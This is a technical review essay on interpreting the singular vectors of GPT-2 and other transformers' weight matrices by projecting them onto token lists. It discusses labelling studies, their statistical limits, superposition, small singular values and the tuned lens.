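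This explanation is only a hypothesis, and the post gives no examples or counts for query-key matrices. More recent work suggests that the singular vectors may be meaningful even if their token lists aren't. In *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) trained a toy model with known features and one attention head. The simplest version had 20 features in 10 dimensions, and the head was trained to attend when one particular feature appeared in the query token and another in the key token. After training, the query-key matrix had a single large singular value. Its left singular vector aligned with one of the two features, and its right singular vector aligned with the other. In a larger version with 20 such pairs, all of them aligned with singular vectors.

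Nobody has a list of the true features of a real language model, so Franco and colleagues tested an indirect prediction. If singular vectors match features, only a few terms of the sum above should account for most of a head's preference for one token over the others. They studied heads that help Pythia-160M, a small open model, choose which of two names correctly completes a sentence. One to four singular vectors typically accounted for most of the preference. When they randomly rotated the singular vectors but kept the singular values, this sparsity disappeared, so a few large singular values can't explain the sparsity.

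The largest terms often belonged to some of the smallest singular values, which is possible because a term also depends on how strongly the two tokens point along uₖ and vₖ. Someone who reads only the first ten or so token lists of a query-key matrix could therefore miss the directions that matter most for a given text. This may help explain the failure in 2022, along with the syntactic explanation. But sparse sums don't show that these directions correspond to words, and Franco and colleagues did not directly examine the features of real models.

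### Labelling by hand

For the first systematic count, Millidge and Black judged whether each of the first 40 read directions of W_in was interpretable in each of the 24 blocks of GPT-2 medium, 960 directions in all. For a direction to count as interpretable, roughly 70–80% of the tokens in its list had to fit one theme. The headline figure happens to be the same range, but it is a share of directions, not of tokens in a single list. They rejected lists that clearly mixed several themes. In the early blocks, many lists seemed to hint at a vague or very broad category, and they usually rejected those too.

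The job took about six hours, or a little over 20 seconds per direction. The researchers estimated that labelling the top 50 vectors of every head would take about 100 hours for GPT-2 medium and about 330 for GPT-2 XL, the largest version, so they made no such count for heads.

The share of directions that passed rose with network depth and was highest at middle singular indices. Millidge and Black acknowledge that the labels were noisy.

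Millidge and Black's threshold is much stricter than the 4 tokens in 30 that Geva and colleagues required for neurons. But the two studies' results can't be compared directly, because Geva and colleagues reported an average share of tokens, while Millidge and Black report the share of directions that pass. A neuron's list could also look better if annotators saw only its top ten tokens, because the strongest matches come first. Showing that singular vectors are more readable than neurons would require testing both in the same way, with annotators who don't know which is which.

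Millidge and Black also don't report how often independent labellers agreed, and they don't describe mixing in lists from random directions. Rejecting doubtful cases should have lowered their count, but they knew that every list came from a trained model and had a hypothesis about what they would find, which could have raised it. Without random lists for comparison, there is no way to tell how much, if at all, this knowledge and hypothesis raised the count.

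### Labelling with GPT-3

The second count covered the first 30 directions of W_in and W_out in every block of GPT-2 small, medium and large. These models have 12, 24 and 36 blocks, so that makes 4,320 directions. Each one went through two steps:

1. A labelling prompt presented the direction's top tokens as a question from a verbal aptitude test. GPT-3 had to name what most of the words had in common, or answer that they shared no meaning.
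2. A verifier prompt presented the same tokens together with the proposed theme. GPT-3 had to answer yes or no to whether the theme fitted.

A direction counted as interpretable only if the first step produced a theme and that theme passed the second step. About 70–80% of the directions met this standard in all three models.

The original GPT-3 often made up new word lists instead of answering the question, so Millidge and Black used a version that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. Its answers depended heavily on the worked examples in the prompt. It found themes everywhere if too many of the example lists had one, and rejected every list if too many didn't. If one of the examples was about fire, it tended to label other lists as being about fire too. Adding an example sometimes made the results much worse. Sampling several answers and taking the best didn't help, because the model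 was usually certain of its answer even when that answer was clearly wrong.

The mostly negative examples in the final labelling prompt and the verifier were both meant to offset GPT-3's tendency to find meaning where there was none. Millidge and Black say that the verifier removed only some of this bias and sometimes rejected sensible themes. Because both steps used GPT-3, a list that misled it during labelling could easily mislead it again during verification.

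Some of the worked examples are questionable. The labelling prompt starts with a list of 15 very common tokens and gives "prepositions" as the correct answer, but only five of them are prepositions, and the rest are mostly articles and punctuation marks. This list would fail the threshold for hand labelling, and it looks just like the list for a typical first singular vector, which the human labellers generally rejected. The example may have led GPT-3 to accept first vectors, which could partly explain why the two counts differ for them. An example in the verifier prompt pairs a list that includes "balloon", "feather", "flying", "Wings" and "FAA" with the claim that its words have nothing in common, and marks that claim as correct.

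Millidge and Black had no correct answers to check the labels against. They found their own labels debatable and sometimes preferred GPT-3's, which also included themes they had missed. They judged prompts by spot-checking a set of familiar lists, a procedure they describe as noisy and possibly biased.

The missing number is how often GPT-3 would accept a list with no real theme. Suppose that a share p of the directions really have a theme, and that GPT-3 accepts a share h of those and a share f of the others. The share it accepts overall is then

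s = p·h + (1 − p)·f

If h is 0.95 and f is 0.1, an observed s of 0.75 means that p is about 0.76. If f is 0.5 instead, p is only about 0.56. Millidge and Black could have estimated f by running lists from random directions through both prompts. They projected random matrices and saw no themes in the resulting lists, but they report no GPT-3 score for them.

The scores for individual matrices are also imprecise. With 30 directions and a true share of 75%, the standard error is about 8 percentage points, so a 10-point difference between two blocks could easily be due to chance.

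### Searching the weights with words

One can also run the method in reverse, starting from words and searching for directions that match them. Millidge and Black wanted to use this to find where in the network a subject is handled, so that they could edit the weights there.

The search turns the query into a residual-stream vector and computes its cosine similarity with every singular vector in the chosen matrices. It returns either the closest matches or everything above a threshold, which they set at 0.15. They report that words close to a known vector's token list lead back to that vector and that the search can also find new vectors, but they don't give a success rate.

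In their example, a set of fire words led to the fire vector in block 22. The search also returned directions for ice and for rain, because these had strongly negative similarities with the query. Someone who searches for fire and wants only fire therefore has to check the sign as well as the size of each match. (The post places the fire vector in head 1 here and in head 3 elsewhere, so one of the numbers is probably a slip.)

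The simplest way to turn the query into a vector is to add up the embeddings of its words. If q is a row of 50,257 numbers, with a 1 for each word in the query and 0 everywhere else, this sum is qW_Uᵀ. Millidge and Black found that it lost too much information. The pseudoinverse of the unembedding worked much better:

x = q W_Uᵀ (W_U W_Uᵀ)⁻¹

This is the vector whose token scores are closest to q in squared error. The two methods give the same direction if W_U W_Uᵀ is a multiple of the identity matrix, but in GPT-2 it isn't. For instance, if all the token vectors share a large component, adding up embeddings produces a query made mostly of that component, which carries little information about the words. The extra factor shrinks this shared component.

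Even so, much is lost. The similarity of about 0.5 mentioned earlier is for a query made of a singular vector's own top tokens. Ordinary queries will usually score lower, which explains why the threshold had to be so low.

A threshold of 0.15 is strict in 1,024 dimensions, where the cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of 1/32, or about 0.03. The threshold is almost five standard deviations from zero. If GPT-2 medium's roughly 74,000 searchable singular vectors were all random, fewer than one would be expected to pass. But they aren't random, and any component that the query shares with many of them will produce extra matches.

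A query that matches a singular vector at the threshold cosine of 0.15 accounts for only about 2% of the vector's squared length, so the rest of the vector could represent something else. The search can also miss a concept entirely if the matrix spreads it over many singular vectors. If a concept were spread evenly over 45 of them, its cosine with each would be just under 0.15, and the search would return nothing.

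## Do later singular vectors make less sense?

If training aligns the strongest directions of a matrix with meaningful ones, token lists should make less sense at higher singular indices. Millidge and Black's hand labels mostly fit this. Across the 24 W_in matrices of GPT-2 medium, the share of readable directions is low at index 1, highest at middle indices, and lower again towards index 40, where the labels stop. With GPT-3's labels, the share stays at about 70–80% from index 1 to index 30 in all three sizes of GPT-2, without the low start or the later decline. Millidge and Black call this "a major inconsistency" and leave it unresolved.

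Neither curve is precise. Each point on the hand-labelled curve is based on 24 yes-or-no judgements, one per block, so its standard error can be as high as 10 percentage points. The GPT-3 curves have 24, 48 or 72 judgements per index, depending on the model. Pooling all 144 gives a standard error of about 4 points. That is precise enough to show the general shapes but not to interpret individual bumps.

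### The frequency vector at index 1

The start is low because the first singular vector almost always sorts tokens by how common they are, and the hand labellers were looking for a theme.

The vector can still be useful, because adding it to the residual stream raises the logits of common tokens and lowers those of rare ones, or the reverse. A model could use that adjustment in almost any text, so it would make sense for training to give the vector a large singular value. If word frequency counts as a pattern, the inverted U in the hand labels becomes a decline from index 1.

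Users of latent semantic analysis, the document-search method, drop extremely common words from the table and give less weight to other frequent ones before they apply the SVD. Millidge and Black's method has no such step, so the first singular vector can reflect token frequency.

In a comment on the post, Davis Brown pointed to *The SVD of Convolutional Weights* (2022) and reported that the top singular direction was systematically less interpretable in image networks too. In one image classifier, it tended to respond to a fur or hair texture, which many classes share.

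Some first vectors do have a clear theme. *From Weights to Concepts* displays four example vectors from CLIP's image encoder. Three are the first vectors of their heads, with the themes red, winter and pairs of things. These are selected examples, and the method favours related concepts when it describes a vector. But an image encoder doesn't predict the next word, so its strongest directions are less likely to reflect word frequency. *Beyond Components* (2025) describes an exception in a language model, a head whose first vector points to feminine words, although that direction mattered little for the pronoun task being studied.

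### Why do the two counts disagree?

The GPT-3 labeller may simply have been too lenient. In the earlier formula, GPT-3 accepts a share h of the readable lists and a share f of the others. If h and f are the same at every index, a change Δp in the true share p of readable directions changes the observed share s by

Δs = (h − f)Δp

With h = 0.95 and f = 0.5, a fall in p from 80% to 50% would appear as a fall from 86% to about 73%. Leniency therefore makes the decline look smaller, but it hides the decline completely only if GPT-3 can't distinguish good lists from bad ones.

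Judging by the labels, GPT-3 could tell them apart to some extent. Its acceptance rate rose from roughly 40–50% in the early blocks to 80–90% in the late ones. If h and f are the same in every block, a 40-point rise means that h − f is at least 0.4, because p can't change by more than 100 points. A 30-point decline in readability with index should then have lowered the acceptance rate by at least 12 points. So this kind of leniency can't be the whole explanation unless the true decline before index 30 is small.

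The two thresholds also differ, and I think this is the most likely cause of the disagreement at later indices. For a list of 15 tokens, the length used in the GPT-3 prompts, the hand labellers' threshold of 70–80% requires 11 or 12 fitting tokens. GPT-3 only had to describe what "most" of the words had in common, which could be as few as 8. If a typical list had 13 fitting tokens at index 10 and 9 at index 30, the hand labels would show a steep decline, while GPT-3 could correctly accept both lists.

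At index 1, the likelier cause is the "prepositions" example in the labelling prompt.

The GPT-3 sweep also stopped at index 30 because querying the model was expensive, and Millidge and Black say that seeing a decline would require more vectors. If most of the decline in the hand labels comes between indices 30 and 40, the two counts hardly conflict over it. The different stopping points can't explain the disagreement at index 1, which both counts include.

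The GPT-3 labels also cover W_out and two other models, but this difference is a weaker explanation because the GPT-3 curve is roughly flat for GPT-2 medium too. For that curve to stay flat while W_in declined with index, W_out would have to improve by about as much.

The hand labels may also exaggerate the decline. The study's tables show singular vectors in order of strength, so the labellers probably knew which lists came from late vectors, and they had hypothesised that early vectors would make more sense.

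Both counts include the first 30 read directions of W_in in each layer of GPT-2 medium, 720 in all, and Millidge and Black released all of GPT-3's answers. Comparing the human and GPT-3 labels for each direction would show whether GPT-3 accepts the same lists as the humans plus some weaker ones, or a different set. Millidge and Black don't report this comparison.

### How far down do the lists stay readable?

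Beyond index 40, the study's only evidence is Millidge and Black's impression from browsing the lists. In attention heads, the lists often start to degrade around index 30 of 64. In MLP matrices, they tend to stay meaningful past index 50 but are mostly unreadable by about 100. Millidge and Black conclude that the MLP matrices are "deeper" and attribute this to their higher rank.

The heads stay readable through a larger share of their pieces, though. Index 30 is almost halfway through a head's 64 pieces, while index 100 is only a tenth of the way through an MLP matrix's 1,024. If the first 30 vectors of every head were readable, the 16 heads of a block would have 480 readable write directions, compared with about 100 for W_out. The real total for the heads must be lower, since some heads are unreadable throughout.

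No study seems to have scored readability across the whole spectrum of singular values, even in 2025 or 2026. *From Weights to Concepts* uses a language model to rate how coherent the descriptions of singular vectors are, but its main results show how the ratings change with the number of concepts in a description, not with the singular vector's index.

*Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (Cho, Yang and colleagues, 2026) scored only the top three singular vectors in each set, from every attention head in Llama 3.2-1B, a small model from Meta. A language model described what activates each vector, using example texts instead of token lists, and the score measures how well that description predicts which other texts activate the vector. Random guessing scores 0.143. One vector that responded to Christmas and related holidays scored 0.93, but many scored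 zero.

These were the strongest directions in their heads, so a late position in the singular order can't explain their poor scores. Cho and colleagues suggest that some respond to something too abstract for this kind of description. They also warn that high scores don't prove much, because the same procedure can produce plausible descriptions of random directions.

### What could make late vectors unreadable?

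Millidge and Black offer two explanations for the decline. The model may not be using the late vectors for much, or it may be using them for obscure patterns in the training data that people find hard to understand. Mixing between neighbouring vectors and superposition are also possible. These explanations make different predictions:

| Explanation | Effect of removing late vectors | Effect of slight noise in the matrix | What would be easier to read |
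|---|---|---|---|
| They do little | Almost none | Lists may change | Nothing |
| They respond to patterns people can't name | Model gets worse | Lists stay similar | Perhaps example texts |
| Neighbours mix | Model gets worse | Lists change within a group | Other directions in the same span |
| Superposition | Model gets worse | Lists may stay similar | A larger set of non-orthogonal directions |

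The idea that late vectors do little is plausible for attention heads. If a head's singular values fall exponentially from about 10 to 0.6, roughly as in the plot discussed earlier, the 30th value is about 2.7, and the first 30 account for about 93% of the sum of squares. The less readable half of the head accounts for only the remaining 7%.

For MLP matrices, the share of the sum of squared singular values that comes from pieces after index 100 depends on the exponent of the power law, which the post doesn't give. The share is 31% if the k-th singular value is proportional to k^(−0.5) and 70% if it is proportional to k^(−0.25), and 70% would be a lot of weight for the model to leave unused.

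A singular value also measures how strongly a matrix can act on an input, not how often such inputs occur. Manvi and Tajreen measured how much of a layer's output on Wikipedia text lies along different directions in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. For W_out in layer 12, the leading singular vectors each captured on average 1.5 percentage points more of the output's squared length than a random direction did. Vectors from separate SVDs of slices of the same matrix captured 12.2 points more. The slice vectors needn't be orthogonal, so their average may be inflated by several of them capturing the same part of the output. Even so, sorting by singular value clearly isn't the same as sorting by use, and readability might follow a different curve under the second ordering.

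Mixing is mainly a concern at high indices in the MLP matrices. The commenter who brought up latent semantic analysis said that its dimensions are interpretable at least after a varimax rotation, which turns the leading vectors within the space they span so that each depends mainly on a few words. Millidge and Black don't report trying this. If it made the lists between index 50 and 100 clearer, the problem would be the choice of vectors within that space rather than the space itself.

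### Superposition and orthogonal directions

The commenter who thought that the size of a matrix matters also gave a more general reason to expect a decline. Suppose a model uses 10,000 feature directions in a residual stream with 768 dimensions. The SVD can return at most 768 directions, and they must be orthogonal, while the features can't all be orthogonal to each other. The commenter argued that if the SVD is seen as a greedy search that takes the most important direction first, its errors may grow as it moves on to less important ones.

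A small example shows how this can happen. Take an MLP with three neurons and a residual stream of two dimensions. Each neuron writes one feature, the features point 120 degrees apart, and their strengths are 3, 2 and 1. The rows of W_out are

(3, 0)
(−1, 1.73)
(−0.5, −0.87)

The SVD gives two write directions, with singular values of 3.24 and 1.87. The first is only 11 degrees from the strongest feature, so its token list would make sense. The second has to be perpendicular to the first, which puts it 41 degrees from the middle feature and 19 degrees from the opposite of the weakest one. Its list would tend to have the middle feature's words at one end and the weakest feature's words at the other, and neither feature gets its own vector. In this example, reading the three neurons one at a time would work better than the SVD.

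The commenter also suggested that features may be rays, not lines. A feature such as "this text is about law" can be strongly present or absent, but it may have no meaningful negative. A singular vector has two ends, so the SVD may pair unrelated features.

The commenter therefore predicted that the low-rank matrices of attention heads would be the easiest to interpret, then the MLP matrices, then the embedding matrix. As evidence, the commenter noted that the first principal components of the token embeddings are interpretable but later ones quickly become less so.

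The GPT-2 results only partly fit this prediction. Heads stay readable for a larger share of their vectors, but MLP matrices stay readable to a higher index, and the study has no systematic count for heads. Query-key matrices also fit the prediction poorly, because they have the same maximum rank as OV matrices but their lists were hardly readable. Low rank is evidently not enough to make vectors readable, although the query-key lists may be hard to read more because those matrices handle syntax and position.

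Millidge and Black replied that they had decomposed weights, not activations, and that a weight matrix needn't pack features as densely as the residual stream does. That would help if each matrix had to represent fewer features than its rank. But W_out has 4,096 neurons writing into 1,024 dimensions, so it could easily write more than 1,024 features, which is too many for the SVD to give each one its own vector.

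Millidge and Black did accept this limit when another commenter raised it. The commenter suggested sparse coding, which looks for a larger set of directions, of which each example combines only a few. Millidge and Black said they were already working on this as a parallel project.

A feature may also occupy a small subspace spanned by several singular vectors, a possibility that Franco and colleagues allow for in their work on query-key matrices. Each vector's token list could then look vague even though the vectors together have a clear function.

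### Small singular values can hold learned structure

One can test whether a matrix has learned anything in its late directions without reading any token lists. Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024), in *Small Singular Values Matter*, did this for Pythia-410m, Llama-3.1-8B and BERT, an older language model from Google. They started from a result in random matrix theory called the Marchenko–Pastur law. If the entries of a large m × n matrix, with m ≤ n, are independent random numbers with mean zero and the same standard deviation s, almost all its singular values lie between

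s√n(1 − √(m/n)) and s√n(1 + √(m/n))

Newly initialised weights follow this law closely, so values outside the range suggest that training has changed the matrix in those directions.

For a 1,024 × 4,096 matrix, the range is 0.5 to 1.5 times s√n, so even the smallest singular value starts at about a third of the largest. A value has to shrink during training to get well below that range. A very small singular value can therefore be learned, and its effect is to make the matrix respond less to one direction than to others.

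The same law casts doubt on Millidge and Black's argument that the slow decline of a head's singular values is some evidence that the head uses most of its available space. In an untrained head with random W_V and W_O, the largest of the 64 singular values would be at most about 2.8 times the smallest, while in the trained head they plotted, the ratio is roughly 17. The trained head's singular values decline faster than a random head's would, so their slow decline isn't evidence that the head uses most of its space.

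Staats and colleagues found singular values outside the random range at both ends of the spectrum in many of the MLP matrices. They checked whether the corresponding singular vectors matched directions along which the layer's inputs vary. In one of BERT's W_in matrices, the vectors at both ends had a cosine of more than 0.5 with one of these directions, which is high for 768 dimensions. The vectors in the middle of the spectrum matched much less closely.

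In Pythia, they also removed a tenth of the singular values at a time from every matrix of a given type and measured how much worse the model predicted text. Removing the largest tenth always did serious damage. For W_in and W_out, removing the smallest tenth did more damage than removing a tenth from the middle. The NeurIPS 2025 version of *Small Singular Values Matter* reports the same general pattern, in which removing values outside the random range does far more damage than removing values inside it.

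The small singular values may matter most for what a model learns late. In one Pythia block, the singular vectors with the largest values began to match the input data within the first 1,000 training steps, while those with the smallest values in the MLP matrices did so only later in training. In BERT, removing the smallest tenth of the singular values after fine-tuning on a question-answering task sharply reduced accuracy, while removing them before fine-tuning made no clear difference to the final accuracy.

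This is good evidence that a direction can be used even if its singular value is small. It is weaker evidence about whether people could recognise a meaning in such a direction, because Staats and colleagues didn't project the vectors onto the vocabulary. They also compared the input data with only the read side of each matrix. For W_in, that side can be projected onto tokens, but for W_out it describes patterns over neurons.

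The tenths are also too coarse to show where readability declines. Pythia-410m has the same width as GPT-2 medium, so the largest tenth of an MLP matrix's singular values covers roughly the first 102. The whole decline that Millidge and Black report, from clear lists near the top to unreadable ones at around index 100, would fit inside that tenth. Removing it does serious damage, but the first few vectors may account for most of the damage, and only a finer test could separate their effect from that of the rest.

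## Why are later layers easier to read?

Both of Millidge and Black's counts show readability increasing with depth, although they differ on how it varies with singular index. In the hand labels for W_in in GPT-2 medium, the share of readable directions rises almost steadily through the network. Counting blocks from zero, the lists are clearest in roughly blocks 15 to 22. They get gradually worse in earlier blocks, and by about block 5 most are unreadable, although a few early vectors are as clear as any late one. Each block's score comes from 40 judgements, so its standard error can be as high as 8 percentage points. That is too large to rank neighbouring blocks, but it can't explain the overall rise.

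GPT-3's acceptance rate shows the same trend, rising from about 40–50% in early layers to 80–90% in later ones. Its early figures are probably higher than those from hand labeling because its threshold was lower. GPT-2 small reaches about the same share of interpretable vectors in 12 blocks as GPT-2 large does in 36, so relative depth seems to matter more than block number.

The rise in interpretability often ends with a dip in the last few blocks. In GPT-2 medium, the dip is large for W_out, whose lists are clearest in the middle of the network, while the lists for W_in improve more steadily. Millidge and Black don't know why the dip occurs, but when they browsed the final block, its lists often looked strange or meaningless. A commenter thought the curves rose and dipped twice, once in each half of the network. Millidge and Black attribute the early dip to noise, which is plausible with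 only 30 directions per matrix.

### Attention heads in GPT-2 small

Neither count covers attention heads. In *Traveling Words*, Raul Molina studied some of the heads in GPT-2 small, which has 12 in each of its 12 blocks. Molina decomposed the OV matrices in blocks 0, 5 and 11 and read both sides of each piece, but found no readable pattern in block 0. In block 5, one head stood out, with terms from politics and chemistry. In block 11, nine of the 12 heads were readable, with subjects such as places, gender, first and last names, and punctuation.

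Molina judges whole heads, so the results don't measure quite the same thing as Millidge and Black's labels. Head 5 of block 11 counts as unreadable, yet its write directions include one with the top tokens "record, records, Record" and another with "reads, read, writing". Head 7 also counts as unreadable, but has several lists of first-person pronouns. Judging whole heads may have hidden clear vectors in blocks 0 and 5 too, but Molina prints the lists only for block 11. Molina also doesn't compare the results with random matrices.

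Even in block 11, read directions are often harder to interpret than write directions. In head 4, for example, the tokens listed for one write direction are "S, s, S", while those for its paired read direction are the fragments "gers, iegel, ki".

*Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) reports a similar trend for the top tokens of whole heads, which are relatively easy to interpret in middle and late layers and harder in early ones. For example, the top tokens of one head in layer 10 include many political words.

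### What early vectors respond to

The lists from early layers do have some structure. Millidge and Black found many that dealt with the form of text, such as adverbs ending in "-ly", pronouns, numbers, proper names or punctuation patterns. Others consisted of word fragments that begin with a space, probably from words that the tokeniser had split badly.

They also found loose groups, which they call association clusters, of words one might expect in a news article or sports coverage. A reader can often sense what such a list is about without being able to name it precisely. The commenter who brought up latent semantic analysis suggested that these clusters might match the dimensions that method finds from word counts, while later layers capture relationships that word counts show less directly. One could easily test this by running latent semantic analysis on similar text and comparing the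 lists.

These observations fit the simplest explanation of the trend, which is that early weights handle content that is harder to put into words. The model has to end up with scores for words, so its late layers have to work with content that words can express. Before that, it has to join fragments into words, work out the grammar and keep track of position. GPT-2's position vectors are as unlikely to give readable lists here as in the query-key matrices. Newer models typically apply position inside the attention calculation instead (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Locate, Steer, and Improve*), so their early layers may handle less positional information.

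The recent Anthropic study *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* used a different method and located reportable representations in a band of intermediate layers (discussed in Dehaene and Naccache, 2026, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*). This gives some indirect support. If early layers hold little that a model can put into words, it's no surprise that their weights project to poor word lists. But the study examined a different model, and its activations rather than its weights, so it doesn't directly explain the GPT-2 labels.

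### The wrong dictionary

The early vectors could also be meaningful in ways the unembedding doesn't reveal. The unembedding maps the final state of the residual stream to tokens, and a vector that an early layer writes passes through many other layers first.

Suppose a layer adds a small vector v to the stream. Token projection shows only the direct effect, vW_U, but the outputs of later layers change as well. For a small v, the change in the final state is roughly v + vR, where the matrix R stands for the combined response of all later layers. Leaving out the final layer norm, the logits then change by about

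v(I + R)W_U

Token projection drops R, the term that comes from later blocks. The last MLP has no later blocks, so R is zero and the projection loses nothing. For block 0 of GPT-2 medium, 23 later blocks contribute to R, and their contribution varies with the text, so at best one can account for their average effect.

The earlier toy model shows how the list can mislead. Suppose an early layer writes the direction (0, 0, 1). Its token list has "the" at the top with a score of 1.00, and every other token scores 0. Suppose a later layer reads this direction and writes 2v₁, or (1.2, 1.6, 0). The stream is then (1.2, 1.6, 1), which gives "fire" 2.80, "flame" 2.64, "the" 1.00, "law" 0.40 and "ice" −2.48. The early direction promotes heat words through the later layer, even though its own list gives them a score of 0.

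Read directions in the middle of the network are also harder to interpret. They respond to what earlier layers have written, and a state that represents "fire" at that depth may not resemble the token vector for "fire".

Molina's results for block 5 may illustrate the problem on the write side. Molina passed the embeddings of common nouns through the OV matrices of all the heads in a block, added the outputs to the original embedding, and looked up the nearest tokens. For "life", block 11 returned "life", but block 5 returned fragments such as "ahon" and "awa". Molina suggests that the heads in block 5 may depend on combinations of input tokens. Another possibility is that their output only makes sense after later layers have processed it.

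### Learned translators

The tuned lens, a 2023 refinement of the logit lens, tries to correct for this. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, by Nora Belrose and colleagues, gives each layer its own translator, which consists of a matrix A and a constant vector b. For a state x at that layer, the tuned lens computes

LN(xA + b)W_U

The translator starts as the identity, so the tuned lens is initially the same as the logit lens. Training then adjusts A and b, but not the model, so that the resulting probabilities match the model's final output as closely as possible. In the toy model, a translator with (1.2, 1.6, 1) as the third row of A would turn the list headed by "the" into the list of heat words.

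Belrose and colleagues found that translated states predicted text better than untranslated ones across the models they tried, and gave other evidence that representations shift with depth. In Pythia-12B, the directions in which the residual stream varies most differed more between layers that were further apart. A translator trained for one layer usually worked almost as well on neighbouring layers, but did worse on layers where the stream varied in different directions.

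The shift is faster in some layers than in others. In the smaller Pythia-6.9B, skipping the first block seriously damaged predictions, but skipping any other single block made almost no difference. The pattern of variation also often changed sharply at the final layer. Millidge and Black similarly describe a large reshaping in the first few layers, small refinements after that, and one big change at the end.

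The dictionary does change, but that alone doesn't show that the change makes early lists unreadable in GPT-2. Belrose and colleagues report that the plain logit lens works reasonably well on that model.

An appendix to the same paper comes closer to a direct test. It puts singular vectors from a small Pythia model through the translators before projecting them. To score a token list, Belrose and colleagues looked up its tokens in a separate word-embedding model and averaged the cosine similarity between them. They then did the same for matrices with the same entries in shuffled order. The translators raised the scores of shuffled matrices too, from about 0.07 to 0.12, so only the gap between real and shuffled matrices is informative:

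| Singular vectors | Gap without translators | Gap with translators |
|---|---|---|
| OV matrix, write directions | 0.047 | 0.051 |
| OV matrix, read directions | 0.005 | 0.008 |
| W_in, read directions | 0.006 | 0.003 |
| W_out, write directions | 0.004 | 0.003 |

Belrose and colleagues write that the gap is consistently larger with translators, but in their results it grows slightly for attention heads and shrinks for the singular vectors of both MLP matrices. The table may contain a copying error, because the scores for real query-key matrices match those for OV matrices to four decimal places. In preliminary experiments on larger models, the improvement was much smaller, and the lists scored poorly with or without translators.

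This weakly supports the wrong-dictionary explanation, but the test wasn't designed to settle the matter. If the dictionary is the problem, the gap should grow most in early layers and hardly at all in late ones. The paper's results can't show this pattern because they give one average for each kind of vector instead of one per layer.

The formula in the appendix also treats read and write directions alike, which is questionable. If a translator sends the state x to y = xA (leaving out the constant), then

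x·u = y·(A⁻¹u)

so a read direction u should go through the inverse of A. The two treatments agree if A is a pure rotation, but not if it stretches some directions more than others. This could be part of the reason why the W_in lists didn't improve.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, warns that translators show what a model is likely to predict and may hide what it is computing at a given layer. It cites the Anthropic study's finding that the tuned lens skips intermediate steps more than the logit lens does. In the toy model, the early direction might stand for heat in a different code, or it might only record that the text mentions a campsite, from which a later layer works out that "fire" is likely. The translator gives the same list of heat words in both cases, but only in the first is the early layer hard to read because it uses a different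 code.

Translators don't always make states more readable either. *LatentLens* (2026) trained them on the image positions of four models that combine a language model with an image encoder. They improved overall results by 1.8 percentage points in one model and worsened them in the other three. In one of those three, they improved early layers but lowered interpretability by 31–44 points in layers 24 to 31. Image positions are an unusual case, but the results show that training a dictionary to match the final prediction doesn't always make it a better guide to what a state contains.

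### Telling the explanations apart

One test is to decode early read directions with the input embedding, which suits the start of the network better than the unembedding does. Millidge and Black have more or less done this, because GPT-2 uses the same token vectors for both. If decoding with the wrong matrix were the main problem, W_in should be fairly readable in block 0, become less readable as the residual stream moves away from the embeddings, and recover towards the end. Instead, interpretability as labelled by hand starts low and rises almost steadily.

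W_out doesn't fit the explanation well either. In GPT-2 medium, its write directions are clearest in the middle blocks, but under this explanation they should be clearest in the last block, where only the final layer norm comes between them and the unembedding. GPT-3 also accepted roughly the same share of early lists in all three sizes of GPT-2, although an early vector in GPT-2 large is followed by about three times as many blocks as one in GPT-2 small.

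The content of the layers must therefore explain at least part of the pattern. In block 0, superposition is a likely cause, since the stream has to represent 50,257 distinct tokens in 1,024 dimensions and a singular vector can easily blend many of them. The last layers may do more to adjust the scores of common tokens. For most of the nouns Molina tried, the heads with the largest outputs in block 11 promoted tokens such as "the" and "and". If the last MLPs do similar work, some of their lists would have no theme.

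Molina's results for block 0 are mixed. Molina compared the OV matrices' read directions with the token embeddings, adjusted for that block's layer norm, and still found nothing interpretable. This favours the content explanation, at least for those heads.

The query-key matrices showed the opposite trend, becoming harder to read in later blocks. Molina passed the embeddings of common nouns through each of these matrices and listed the tokens that the head would attend to. In block 0, three heads matched a word with itself, and others matched it with words that often come before it, such as "battery" or "wild" for "life". In blocks 5 and 11, Molina found no meaningful patterns. So some early heads are quite readable with the right dictionary.

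These lists come from whole matrices, but some individual singular vectors in block 0 made sense too. One singular component in head 0 linked "self", "class" and "import" with "Python". This is a partial exception to the failure Millidge and Black reported for query-key matrices in GPT-2 medium.

The embedding test would be more informative in a model with separate embedding and unembedding matrices. One could score each read direction with both dictionaries at every depth, and with shuffled matrices for comparison. If the embedding did clearly better in the first few blocks, that would support the wrong-dictionary explanation. If both dictionaries gave poor token lists, content or superposition would be the more likely cause.

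A commenter's question under the original post suggests a test that would take more compute: training a model so that it can output its prediction after any block. Millidge and Black expected this to align the whole residual stream closely with the unembedding. If early vectors in such a model were still unreadable, misalignment with the unembedding would be an unlikely explanation. But the training might also change what the early layers do, so it would be harder to draw a conclusion if the early vectors became readable.

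Researchers can also describe an early vector without a dictionary, using the text that activates it, as Millidge and Black planned to try. Cho and colleagues described attention heads in Llama 3.2-1B this way, basing each description on the 16 examples, out of 5 million tokens of text, that most strongly activated one end of a singular vector. If an early vector's texts yield an accurate description but its token list is meaningless, the dictionary is more likely to be the problem. If neither the texts nor the token list makes sense, the vector may respond to something that people can't easily name, or it may be a blend.

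Example texts show what a vector responds to, so they are a natural test for read directions. Testing a write direction requires adding the vector to the residual stream and seeing which words become more likely. In Gemma-2-2B, the results of this steering match the token projection mainly in late layers, as expected if later layers transform what early layers write.

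## Does the finding hold in other models?

Attention heads in Llama 2, Pythia and CLIP also have singular vectors with clear themes, but most of the evidence comes from heads that researchers picked out. The main examples come from four heads in Llama 2-7B and six in Pythia-6.9B. Researchers have made wider measurements in the last four layers of one CLIP model, and with a different method that reads each attention head as a table of token pairs.

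All of this evidence concerns OV matrices. The MLP results from the small Pythia model discussed earlier are discouraging, because the lists scored hardly better than those from shuffled matrices.

### Llama 2: heads chosen by the text that activates them

Ferrando and Voita studied Llama 2-7B, a 2023 model from Meta with 1,024 heads. They first measured which heads matter for which kinds of text. Each new state y of the residual stream is a sum of contributions z, and they scored each contribution by how close it comes to the sum:

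proximity(z, y) = max(‖y‖₁ − ‖z − y‖₁, 0)

Here ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's coordinates. A contribution's importance is its proximity divided by the total proximity of all contributions. If y = (3, 1) is the sum of (2, 1) and (1, 0), the proximities are 3 and 1, so the first contribution's importance is 75%.

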